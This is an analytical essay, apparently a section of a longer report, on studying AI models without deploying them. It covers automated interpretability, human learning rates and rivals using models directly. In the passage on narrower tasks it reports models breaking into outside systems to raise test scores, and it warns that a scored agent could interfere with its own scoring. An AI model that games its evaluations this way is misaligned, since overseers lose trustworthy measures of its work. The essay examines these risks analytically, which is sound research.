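Even these experiments mostly test claims about the model. Balsam says Goodfire has recovered the evolutionary tree of life from Evo 2 and the periodic table from models trained on chemical data. Both results are impressive, but they are rediscoveries, and a new claim would still need an independent test.

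### The objection

The case against using AI assistants in a study-only programme goes like this:

1. To keep pace with its rivals, the programme must extract and test claims much faster than people can by hand.
2. Only capable AI assistants can work that fast.
3. Running these assistants and relying on their output is a form of deployment.
4. The programme's rule is to learn from models without deploying them.
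5. The programme must therefore either break its rule or fall behind.

The third premise is correct on a strict reading. Using GPT-4 to label neurons counts as direct use, because nobody understands how it arrives at its descriptions.

The first premise combines two kinds of work with different requirements. AI assistants can already extract and label features quickly, but this helps little if confirmation is the slowest stage. To speed up the whole programme, AI would also have to choose the most promising claims, design the experiments and perhaps run them, which would be much closer to ordinary deployment than labelling is.

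### A weaker assistant

A programme could use an assistant weaker than the model it studies. If thousands of companies already run that assistant, using it to label features adds very little risk. The feature for people called James shows that a small model can write a usable label for a feature in a larger one.

An assistant can easily name neurons, but the one in the 2023 project interpreted few of them, even though it was much stronger than the model it studied. A weak assistant is most likely to fail on features that represent things people don't already know, which are the features most useful to a study-only programme, because it will tend to describe an unfamiliar pattern as the nearest familiar one.

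The cat and car neuron shows how convincing such a mistake can be. "Cat faces and the fronts of cars" accurately described the images people had looked at, and experts accepted it for years. An assistant that saw the same images would probably write something similar, and its description would score well on more pictures of cats and cars. The problem would show up only if somebody thought to test other images, such as V-shaped flames.

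Another way to weaken an assistant is to take a capable one and remove its dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget cybersecurity material, and found that most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A programme that relied on such a method might therefore have a more dangerous assistant than its staff realised.

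### A narrower task

The programme could instead limit what the assistant can do. It would receive passages and activity levels, return a one-sentence description, and have no access to the internet or other software. A separate system would test the description on new passages and discard it if it scored badly. The assistant could be quite capable, because nobody would have to trust its descriptions untested.

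This is a good arrangement for labelling, but the tests often rely on another language model, which may have learned from much the same text as both the assistant and the model under study. Suppose a feature responds to a common textbook mistake about how a drug works. If the assistant has learned the same mistake, it might label the feature "correct descriptions of the drug". A judge model that has also learned the mistake would predict the feature's activity well, and the label would pass. Using models from different companies helps only if their training data contain different mistakes. A pharmacologist or an experiment would be a better check.

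The restrictions are also hard to keep once the assistant does more than labelling. A research agent has to write and run code, and an agent that inspects a frontier model needs a large computing cluster and access to the model's parameters. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that models broke into outside systems in 2026 to get better test scores. An agent scored on its descriptions could have a similar incentive to interfere with the scoring.

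Balsam says building guardrails is easier than deciding when to apply them without blocking legitimate research. Silico currently uses only models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Goodfire adds its own safeguards. A study-only programme that subscribed to Silico would therefore depend on two companies that deploy their models, and partly on their judgement about what is safe.

### Computation without action

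The most persuasive defence of using AI for the inspection is that Microscope AI was meant to prevent models from acting in the world, not to avoid all computation. The inspection itself requires computation, since researchers have to run text through a model to see which neurons are active. It still counts as Microscope AI because nobody acts on the model's output.

The original proposal supports this reading. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes learning about the world "without directly taking actions in it", and allows people to act on the insights "in some automated way". Hubinger goes further in the same post, suggesting that the alien concepts Olah expected in very capable models might be a problem only for human overseers. He suggests that interpretability could keep improving, or at least stay high, with an "amplified overseer", someone whose judgement AI systems extend,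 for instance by breaking a difficult question into parts and working on each.

Using AI to help a person inspect a model helps only if the person still understands the result. Suppose an assistant studies a medical model and reports that a combination of two blood tests gives early warning of kidney failure. A hospital that changes its treatment because the report sounds convincing is using the assistant as an oracle. If a trial confirms the report first, the hospital is relying on the trial, and how the assistant reached its conclusion matters much less.

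Duede argues that scientists can use an opaque model for leads as long as they justify the results in some other way. This gives a study-only programme a good reason to use AI assistants, but the programme then needs another reason not to use the output of the model it is studying in the same way. The obvious reason is danger, since the model under study may be more capable than the assistant and less well tested, and people may know less about what it will do.

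Programmes that accept this reason should change their rule. A ban on using any output that nobody understands would exclude nearly all automated interpretability, so the objection holds against such a ban. A rule that limits which models may run, what they can reach and what tests must come before action is easier to defend but harder for outsiders to check, because a capable assistant that labels neurons could also design products.

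### From no help to full automation

The amount of AI help can vary a great deal, and each increase gives up something different:

| Level of help | What the programme gains | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| People inspect units by hand | Specialists see the evidence themselves | Coverage, since one person can review about 4,000 units a year |
| Ordinary software summarises the activity | Results that anyone can reproduce | Accuracy on the more complex units |
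| A confined assistant writes labels | Labels for millions of units | Certainty about labels, most of which nobody will have time to read |
| Research agents experiment on the model | Tests of what units do, for tens of dollars each | The assurance that no capable AI system has access to code and a cluster |
| AI chooses which claims people study | Less demand on scarce specialists | Control over what people notice |
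| AI acts on the findings | Speed closer to that of rivals who use their models directly | Human understanding before action |

The fifth level is riskier than it may seem. If an assistant reduces 34 million features to the 50 it ranks as most promising, it strongly influences what people decide, even though they still make every decision and the programme appears to follow the original proposal. It may also pass over unfamiliar features because it cannot describe them well. Specialists could partly guard against this by reviewing a random sample of the rejected features, though that would use up some of the time saved.

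The right level also depends on the model under study. An agent that inspects a small network trained on yeast DNA gains access to little that could cause harm, so a programme can reasonably let it run experiments. With a frontier model that developers consider too dangerous to deploy, the agent would have access to the system the programme is trying to contain. It would be safer to limit the agent to confined labelling and have people run the experiments, though that would be much slower.

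## How fast people can learn what is extracted

AI systems can label millions of features cheaply, but a programme that studies models without deploying them gains nothing from a label until somebody understands it well enough to reason with it. Psychologists have measured how quickly people take in information, remember it and pick up skills. None of these measurements involved people learning about the insides of neural networks, so they put only rough limits on the programme's pace.

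### Ten bits a second

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, used bits to compare the speed of very different activities. For each one, they estimated how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, and ignored variations that made no difference to the task. A fast typist, for example, copies 120 words a minute. A random letter would carry nearly five bits, but English is so predictable that each character adds only about one:

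2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Slow fingers don't seem to explain why people take in information so slowly. In blindfolded Rubik's cube solving, competitors study the scrambled cube before they solve it, so the studying can be timed separately. Identifying one arrangement among all the possible ones takes about 65 bits, and a record holder did it in 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits a second. The champion at memorising random binary digits managed about five bits a second. The senses supply roughly a billion bits a second, but people act on almost none of them.

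Ten bits a second is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister themselves list reading at 28 to 45 bits a second and object recognition at 30 to 50. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), an article on brain implants, adds that all the estimates come from people using their natural bodies on a fixed task. The estimate's main weakness for a study-only programme is that it doesn't measure understanding, since a typist can copy a page of organic chemistry at full speed without learning any chemistry.

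### What stays in memory

Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated how much people retain of what they take in. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, describes the method. Landauer collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words and short pieces of music. A few minutes to several days later, they took tests, such as multiple-choice questions, that could detect even a vague memory. Landauer often compared their scores with those of people who had never seen the material, to allow for good guesses. He then converted the difference into bits and divided it by the time spent studying.

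Landauer estimated that people remember about two bits a second, whatever the material. Over a lifetime, that is roughly a billion bits, or a few hundred megabytes. Merkle thinks the estimate is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten. It leaves out physical skills, such as riding a bicycle, and working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about at the moment. Landauer acknowledged the estimate's limits in the title of a follow-up article, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988).

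At Landauer's rate of two bits a second, someone who studied for 2,000 hours would retain about 14 million bits. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) puts an average adult's knowledge of English at slightly less, 12.5 million bits, most of it about the meanings of words. But people take about 18 years to acquire this knowledge, at nearly 2,000 bits a day, an amount that would take 17 minutes at Landauer's rate.

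The comparison suggests that storage doesn't limit how fast people learn something structured, though it is a little unfair because children learn many other things in those years. A child has to work out a word's meaning from many uses, and researchers studying an unfamiliar feature are in much the same position.

### Practice and prior knowledge

Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, came closer to measuring understanding. They analysed 1.3 million answers from students using online practice systems for mathematics, science and languages. Each system divided its subject into small skills, such as finding the area of a circle, and gave students help when they made mistakes. For each student and skill, the researchers fitted a straight line:

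log(p / (1 − p)) = starting level + learning rate × number of earlier tries

Here p is the chance of a correct answer. Both the starting level and the learning rate could vary between students and between skills. Students typically started at about 65% correct, even after lectures or reading, and each try multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.1. A typical student needed about seven tries to reach 80%.

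Learning rates differed surprisingly little. A student at the 25th percentile for starting knowledge needed about 13 tries to reach 80%, while one at the 75th needed about four. A student at the 25th percentile for learning rate needed eight tries, and one at the 75th needed seven. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024), in *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, found a similar pattern among more than 15,000 students, though all three worked for the company that makes the tutoring software they studied. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* (2025) also found it in college chemistry.

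The similarity may come partly from how the researchers fitted the lines. People usually improve quickly at first and then more slowly, so a line through a student's first five tries is steeper than one through the first hundred. In *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) refitted the same model using at most ten tries per student on each skill. In the 20 datasets where this was possible, the estimated spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118%, while the spread in starting knowledge hardly changed. The average learning rate also rose, which makes the figure of seven tries less certain too.

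Justin Skycak objects in *Critique of Paper* that the study counts only what students gain from practice. A student who learns a lot from the first explanation, and then needs little practice, can therefore have the same measured learning rate as one who learns almost nothing from it.

The study also looked only at material that teachers already knew. Somebody had divided the subject into skills, written the exercises and supplied the right answers. A newly extracted feature comes with none of these, so seven tries is an optimistic estimate for learning one. The result about starting knowledge is more useful because it held up when Lee and colleagues refitted the model. If it applies to researchers, a programme would gain more from hiring people who already know the subject than from looking for unusually fast learners.

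### Chess concepts from inside AlphaZero

The closest thing to a direct test of microscope AI comes from chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, took concepts from the internals of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. They worked as follows:

1. They collected positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. The stronger version had presumably learned something late in its training that mattered in these positions.
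2. They compared AlphaZero's internal activity along the line of play it chose with its activity along lines it rejected. A candidate concept was a pattern that was consistently stronger along the chosen line, or consistently weaker if the point of the plan was to avoid something.
3. They used positions that showed the concept clearly to train a weaker version of AlphaZero, and checked whether it then chose the stronger version's moves in positions it had not seen.
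4. They kept concepts that were easier to describe using patterns from AlphaZero's games than using patterns from the games of top human players.
5. They gave the grandmasters some positions to solve, let them study AlphaZero's play in examples of the concept, and tested them on new positions.

All four grandmasters improved, which is good evidence that people can learn something from a model's internals that isn't in top players' games. Nobody seemed to have managed this with go when Filan looked.

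Only about 17 of every 1,000 candidate concepts got that far. The third step removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the fourth removed 27.1% of the rest. A study-only programme that extracted a million candidates of similar quality would be left with about 17,000, and would still have to find out which ones people could learn.

The weaker networks also had a better controlled test than the grandmasters. Some of the networks trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and these improved much less on the concept than the ones that trained on examples of it. The grandmasters' new scores were compared with their own earlier ones, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to the puzzles. The grandmasters were also among the best prepared students in the world and could grasp the idea by studying a few positions, whereas a weaker player might need someone to explain it first in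 words.

### Go players after AlphaGo

Go offers far more data, though from people who learned by watching programs play. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and other very strong programs appeared over the next two years. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It scored each move by using the program KataGo to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the best move KataGo could find.

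The scores had risen comparatively little in 66 years. After 2016, they rose sharply. The researchers compared players with themselves, so the rise doesn't simply reflect better players entering the game. They also looked separately at the first move in each game that took it off any path in the earlier records:

| Kind of move | Gain in quality score after 2016–17 | Gap from other moves before | Gap from other moves after |
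|---|---|---|---|
| First new move of a game | 1.11 | 0.61 lower | 0.09 lower |
| All other moves | 0.60 | — | — |

Leaving the known paths had been a costly habit, and it became nearly free.

Players seem to have done more than memorise the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues looked only at the moves that differed from KataGo's choice, about 60% of the total, and found that these had improved too. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, even though almost every game has reached a position nobody has played before by move 21. Players also responded better just after an opponent departed from the program's recommendations, when a memorised sequence would no longer help.

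There was no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, so something else that changed around 2016 may have contributed. But the improvement followed decades of little progress, and its timing makes the programs the most likely cause. The profession learned from the programs within about five years, and its members seem to have done more than copy them.

This is more encouraging about human learning than about study-only programmes. Go players could ask a running Go program about any position and get an immediate answer, which is close to ideal for practice. A programme that switched its model off after extracting the concepts could give people a book of examples, but they could not ask the model about positions the book left out.

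### Rules that help and rules that harm

Learning from a written rule is a better model of what a study-only programme offers. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Stephen Muggleton, Ute Schmid and colleagues (2018) tested a standard that the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed in 1988, which requires a machine to teach people what it has learned, so that they perform better than people who study only the original examples. Their system learns short logical rules about relations, like the rule that a grandparent is the parent of a parent. Participants could not work out the relation from examples, but they applied it correctly once they had the machine's definition. Some ideas are apparently hard to discover but easy to use, and a study-only programme needs ideas of this kind.

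Learned programs often contain intermediate concepts that the machine invented and that have no meaningful names. In the same experiments, participants found programs with such concepts harder to understand, and the length of the programs was not the only reason.

A bad explanation can also do harm. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Lun Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2021) taught people to play simple two-player games, some with the help of machine-learned rules and some by practice alone. Compared with practice alone, suitable rules led to significantly better play and unsuitable rules to significantly worse play. The researchers propose that a suitable rule has to be simple enough to learn and has to take less mental effort to apply than working out the answer in the ordinary way.

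A later study by the same group, *Explanatory Machine Learning for Sequential Human Teaching* (2023), found that people learned better when they were taught simpler concepts before the harder ones that built on them. A programme would therefore need people who can arrange its findings into a course, as well as people who can extract them.

All of these experiments used small tasks with rules that fit on a page, and the participants were not experts, so the results don't show how a pharmacologist would cope with a correct but awkward account of how 20 genes interact. Still, a correct explanation sometimes left people worse off than no explanation, so a programme should test whether its findings help people before counting them as learned.

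### The reading budget

Before anybody can learn a finding, somebody has to notice it among the candidates. A minute per unit is barely enough to read a description and look at a few examples, and a working year has about 2,000 hours. The reading then takes this long:

| What people read | Hours | One person | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons | 5,120 | 2.6 years | Just over a week |
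| Ten million features | 166,667 | 83 years | 10 months |
| The 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet | 566,667 | 283 years | 2.8 years |
| Every pair of GPT-2 XL's neurons | 786 million | 393,000 years | 3,930 years |

One person could work through GPT-2 XL, a small, old model, in less time than a doctorate takes. Ten million features are too many for one person, but a large laboratory could manage them, and its wage bill would be small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The pairs of neurons that worry Nanda are far too many even for 100 people.

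By Landauer's estimate, a minute of study leaves about 120 bits in memory, enough for a sentence of roughly 20 words. So if the reader of GPT-2 XL never lost concentration and forgot nothing later, they might remember a one-line description of each neuron, but they still wouldn't know how the neurons work together.

### The burden of knowledge

Even a few new findings add to what the next generation of researchers has to learn. The economist Benjamin Jones describes this problem in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). As a field grows, people who want to add to it must either train for longer or learn a smaller part of it. Those who specialise can do less alone and have to work in teams.

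Jones tested this on records of American inventors. Over time, inventors' age at first invention rose, they moved between fields less often, and their teams grew. In fields that built on more earlier knowledge, inventors were more specialised and worked in larger teams, but their age at first invention hardly differed. People faced with more to learn seem to respond mostly by specialising.

In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), Jones found that Nobel laureates and other noted inventors at the end of the twentieth century were about six years older when they did their great work than those at the beginning. They also started producing major ideas about eight years later in life.

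Longer compulsory schooling or more competition for research posts could explain part of these trends. Knowledge can also become easier to learn. Students now learn calculus as teenagers, though it took Newton and Leibniz to invent it. The burden grows only when a field adds material faster than it finds simpler ways to teach it.

A successful study-only programme would add unusually fast to what newcomers to a field must learn. Suppose it produced 40 findings a year in one field and each took a specialist a week to learn well. A newcomer arriving after ten years would face 400 weeks of study, or about eight years, in addition to ordinary training. Newcomers would instead learn only part of it, and the field would split into narrower specialities.

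### Why nobody has to learn everything

Most people who benefit from a finding never need to understand where it came from, so the problem is smaller than these figures can make it look. As with the sepsis score, a few researchers can learn something once and hospitals can then apply it to every patient. Most of science already works this way, and it is the main reason that people learning at a few bits a second have been able to build modern medicine.

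Teams also divide the work. A mathematician, a biologist and a statistician can test a claim together without learning each other's fields, as long as each can rely on the others' part. The teams Jones describes are therefore a way to deal with the burden of knowledge as well as a drawback of it.

Good abstractions reduce how much people have to learn. The 118 chemical elements form 6,903 pairs, but chemists can work out how most pairs react from the groups of the periodic table, so they learn the groups and remember the exceptions. If ten million features fell into 5,000 families, and a person needed an hour to learn each family, the reading time would fall from 83 years to two and a half. But somebody would first have to find the families, and the alien concepts that Olah expected in very capable models may not fit any family people can recognise.

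A programme can also ignore most of what it extracts. The published cases yielded less than one new confirmed finding a year, which people can easily keep up with. Learning would become the limit only if AI made extraction and confirmation so much faster that findings piled up, as AI-written code and proofs already do for the people who check them.

Filtering findings is risky because nobody knows in advance which ones will be decisive. If a filter kept 10,000 of ten million features, a specialist who spent half an hour on each would need two and a half years, which is feasible. But the results would depend on the filter, which may discard unfamiliar features, just as an AI assistant that ranks them might. The third step of the chess project had a similar weakness, because it removed any concept that the weaker network couldn't learn, even if a grandmaster could have learned it.

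### Ideas that one person has to join

Hiring helps most when the findings are separate from one another. Twice as many readers can read twice as many features, and the same is true of specialists learning results. Hiring helps much less when a discovery depends on someone seeing that two findings are related.

Suppose 100 people divide ten million features at random, so that each reads 100,000 of them. The chance that two related features are in the same person's share is only one in 100. For three related features, it is one in 10,000. The readers could overlap, so that every possible combination reaches at least one of them. But if n people are reading and a discovery needs k features, each person must then read at least this share of the total:

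share ≥ 1 / n^(1/k)

At a minute per feature, that takes each person at least this long:

| Features that one person must have read | With 100 people | With 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 months | About two days |
| 2 | 8.3 years | 10 months |
| 3 | 18 years | 3.9 years |

With 100 times as many people, the reading takes a hundredth of the time if each feature matters on its own, a tenth if features matter in pairs, and more than a fifth if they matter in threes. These are minimum times for reading the features, and they don't allow for readers forgetting features or missing the connection between them.

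Real teams do better than this because they don't divide the work at random. They can give all the features about blood clotting to one haematologist, and software can point out features that tend to be active together. A colleague can also explain in an hour what took a month to learn. These methods work best for connections that somebody expects. The knot theorem joined two branches of mathematics that had few known links, so a laboratory that sorted its features by branch would have given the two halves to different people.

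The knot project succeeded because its network reduced the geometry to three inputs, few enough for one mathematician to consider at once. Not every discovery will reduce to so few. Zheng and Meister point out that people can follow only one line of thought at a time, and that even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another. A hundred players could examine a hundred moves at once, but they could not divide up a single line of play, because each move depends on the one before.

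Adding people doesn't shorten the time each one needs to learn a finding. In the invented programme from the first section, a finding took five months to learn, and people could learn up to 60 findings a year. Hiring could raise that limit, but the learning time would fall only if the learners already knew more or the findings became simpler.

A finding that depends on 30 interacting genes may be impossible to simplify. A computer can calculate what happens when all 30 change, and a trial can test the result. But doctors who act on that result would be trusting a calculation none of them can follow, just as if they had asked the original model.

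## What a rival gains by using models directly

A rival that uses its models directly can test a model's answer and act on it without waiting for doctors to understand how 30 genes interact. This advantage is easy to exaggerate, because the rival still has to review code and recruit patients for trials. In a fair comparison, both sides have the same model, equally good staff and the same duty to test anything that could hurt people, but only the rival may act on outputs that nobody understands. The rival can also inspect its models whenever that seems worthwhile, so it has every method available to a study-only programme.

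### Why tools tend to become agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by Gwern, makes the best-known argument for the rival, which Olah mostly accepted in 2019. Gwern distinguishes tools, such as navigation apps, which give people answers to act on, from agents, such as self-driving cars, which take the actions themselves. He expects agents to win because they will be faster and more intelligent. Microscope AI should lose by even more, because it is slower than a tool: people have to understand an answer before they use it.

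Part of the argument is that when software speeds up most of a process, the steps that people perform take up a growing share of the time. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a person who approves each trade causes half of the delay, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed. As the software improves, the firm gains more by removing the person, though it also loses a chance to stop mistakes early. When software at the trading firm Knight Capital malfunctioned, losses mounted before people could work out what was wrong and intervene.

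People may also stop being useful for checking a model's work. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves, but later players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. According to Gwern, by about 2007 teams increasingly won because the opposing team's human player had made a mistake, sometimes a misclick.

The rest of the argument is about learning. Gwern thinks that a system that can choose its actions will also become better at prediction, because it can choose:

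- which parts of an input to concentrate on
- how long to compute before answering
- which examples to train on
- how to design and adjust its own network
- which experiments to run

In simple cases, choosing examples can greatly reduce the number a model needs. Suppose a model must find the point between 0 and 1 at which the right answer changes from no to yes. With random examples, it needs about 1/ε to locate the point to within ε. If it can choose, it tests the midpoint of the remaining range each time, which halves the range, so it needs only about log₂(1/ε). Locating the point to within a thousandth would take about 1,000 random examples or ten chosen ones. Real problems are rarely this simple, but Gwern also points to AlphaGo, which reached a professional level by learning from human games and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

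The objection that a study-only programme limits what models can learn is weaker than the objection that it is slow. A developer can let a model choose its training examples, or play millions of simulated games, before anyone deploys it. AlphaZero, the source of the chess concepts that grandmasters learned, trained by playing simulated games. To allow training like AlphaZero's, the programme would have to relax Hubinger's first step, because a model that learns to win games may well be optimising. Even then, the programme would be slower than using models directly, and it could not let a model run its own experiments in the real world.

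Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train. Regulation and fear of rare disasters may also delay them. He expects these obstacles to slow the shift to agents but not to remove the pressure for it.

### Hundreds of proofs in one day

Mathematics offers recent evidence of how quickly models can produce results when used directly. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released, covering 372 groups of results on open problems. The average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. The model attempted about 4,000 problems, so even if every attempt cost as much as an average result, the total would be $400,000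 to $4 million.

The claims are in very different states of verification:

| What OpenAI released or reported | Amount |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | About 4,000 |
| Groups of results published | 372 |
| Claimed as full solutions | 63%, or about 234 |
| Claimed as solutions of special cases | 27%, or about 100 |
| Accompanied by a complete proof that a computer has checked | 42%, or about 156 |
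| Manuscripts withdrawn within a day | 3 |
| Other manuscripts revised | 14 |

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* attributes all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the two others relied on. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites, at second hand, a company representative who said that about half of the results were released without full verification. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the independent panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings.

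Few people understand the results, even where they may be correct. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids, shows how far human understanding can lag behind a model's results. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that mathematicians were still trying to follow the solution more than seven weeks after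 it was announced.

Among the prominent cases described earlier, inspecting models produced three new, confirmed findings in nearly five years. Even if only the 156 results with checked proofs hold up, OpenAI's release would contain about 50 times as many. Most of them would not yet count towards a study-only programme's insight throughput, because so few people understand them. But a rival that wants a faster algorithm, for example, only needs to know that the algorithm works.

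Biologists have similarly used AlphaFold without waiting for a theory of folding. In 2022, a year after describing the system, Google DeepMind published predicted structures for about 200 million proteins, which researchers could use immediately.

### Claude's share of the work at Anthropic

A rival may gain most by using its models to build better ones. Anthropic now publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development is done by its model Claude. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of this work as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, while The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude leads or collaborates with people on more than 90% of the work,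 but it does not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. A laboratory could hand a quarter of its tasks to AI and finish no sooner if the other tasks were the bottleneck. Anthropic also calculated the figures itself from internal records such as Slack messages. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, warns that public evidence on this subject depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes other measures, such as the share of a laboratory's research budget spent on capital.

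Anthropic's staff also report large gains in speed. *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic employees, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the company's newest model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up AI progress greatly.

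### Where people slow the rival down

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that human code review has become a new bottleneck. Its staff also have far more new ideas and tools than they can pursue. In a security project, the bottleneck similarly moved from finding software vulnerabilities to fixing them after Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found more than 10,000 serious ones in the first weeks.

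Software developers elsewhere show the same pattern. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Most of the extra code evidently did not become extra products. Downloads are an imperfect measure of value, since a program for one company's warehouse may be valuable but have few users.

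Research can fail later, when someone judges the result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), agents worked on questions from two unpublished studies. The agents did all the engineering, but the studies' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, but they show that an agent can finish the work without producing something an expert will accept.

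Anthropic's own experiment turned out better, though its target was clearer. Its agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how far they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of this gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000 in computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so a rival that relied on the score alone would have overestimated what it had found.

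### Checking an answer without understanding it

A rival can replace understanding with verification when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Lean, the language OpenAI used for its checked proofs, makes this possible in mathematics. Someone writes a precise statement of the theorem and a proof with every step explicit, and a computer checks that each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. The check works whether a person or a model wrote the proof, and whether or not anyone can follow it. A rival could generate 1,000 attempts, discard those that fail and use the rest.

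Tests do a similar job for software. Anthropic regularly asks its models to make a small AI training program run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Nobody has to understand the new code to see that it is faster and passes the checks. Anthropic cautions that the result depends on how inefficient the original program was, so it doesn't mean that real training would run 52 times faster.

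A result can pass a formal check and still be wrong if the statement being checked is wrong. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a sorting program works, and writes the requirement as "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list would pass, because the programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems.

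A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof does not correspond to the argument in the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a real solution, so the theorem is probably true. But a mathematician who studies the paper may be trying to understand a different proof from the one the computer checked.

Ordinary tests also let some wrong answers through, which matters more as problems get harder and the model is right less often. A test might pass every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If the model is right in 100 of 1,000 attempts, the test passes those 100 and about nine wrong answers, so roughly 92% of the answers the rival keeps are correct. If the model is right only once in 1,000 attempts, the test passes that answer and about ten wrong ones, so only 9% of them are correct. The rival can repeat the test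 or add a stricter one, but this helps only if the second check catches mistakes the first one missed.

Many claims have no quick test. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that long proofs in specialised fields are hard to verify without expert review. Outside mathematics, nobody can write "this drug is safe for 30 years" in a form a computer can check. Anthropic concedes that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use. A rival in medicine therefore has to wait for many of the same trials as a study-only programme.

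A proof checker also can't determine whether a result is new or important. After OpenAI announced progress on soficity, a problem about algebraic structures called groups, the mathematician Fournier-Facio told Scientific American that two recent papers showed people had not been stuck on it. He thought the company's publicity had overlooked those papers. Overlooking earlier work affects who deserves credit more than whether a rival can use the result, but a rival that misjudges what others already know may spend its time on the wrong problems.

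### How much the human steps cost

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, shows how much the remaining human steps slow each side:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI accelerates, and s is how many times faster AI makes that share. Suppose a project would take 100 days without AI and s is 50. If AI accelerates 90 days of a rival's work, those days shrink to 1.8 and the other ten remain, so the rival finishes in 11.8 days, about 8.5 times as fast as without AI. If AI accelerates only 50 days of a study-only programme's work, those days shrink to one and the other 50 remain, so the programme finishes in 51 days, about 2.0 times as fast. The rival is therefore about 4.3 times as fast as the programme.

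These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a study-only programme. The gap depends heavily on which values one chooses:

| Rival's p | Programme's p | s | Rival's speed-up | Programme's speed-up | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 50 | 8.5 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | Unlimited | 10 | 2 | 5 |
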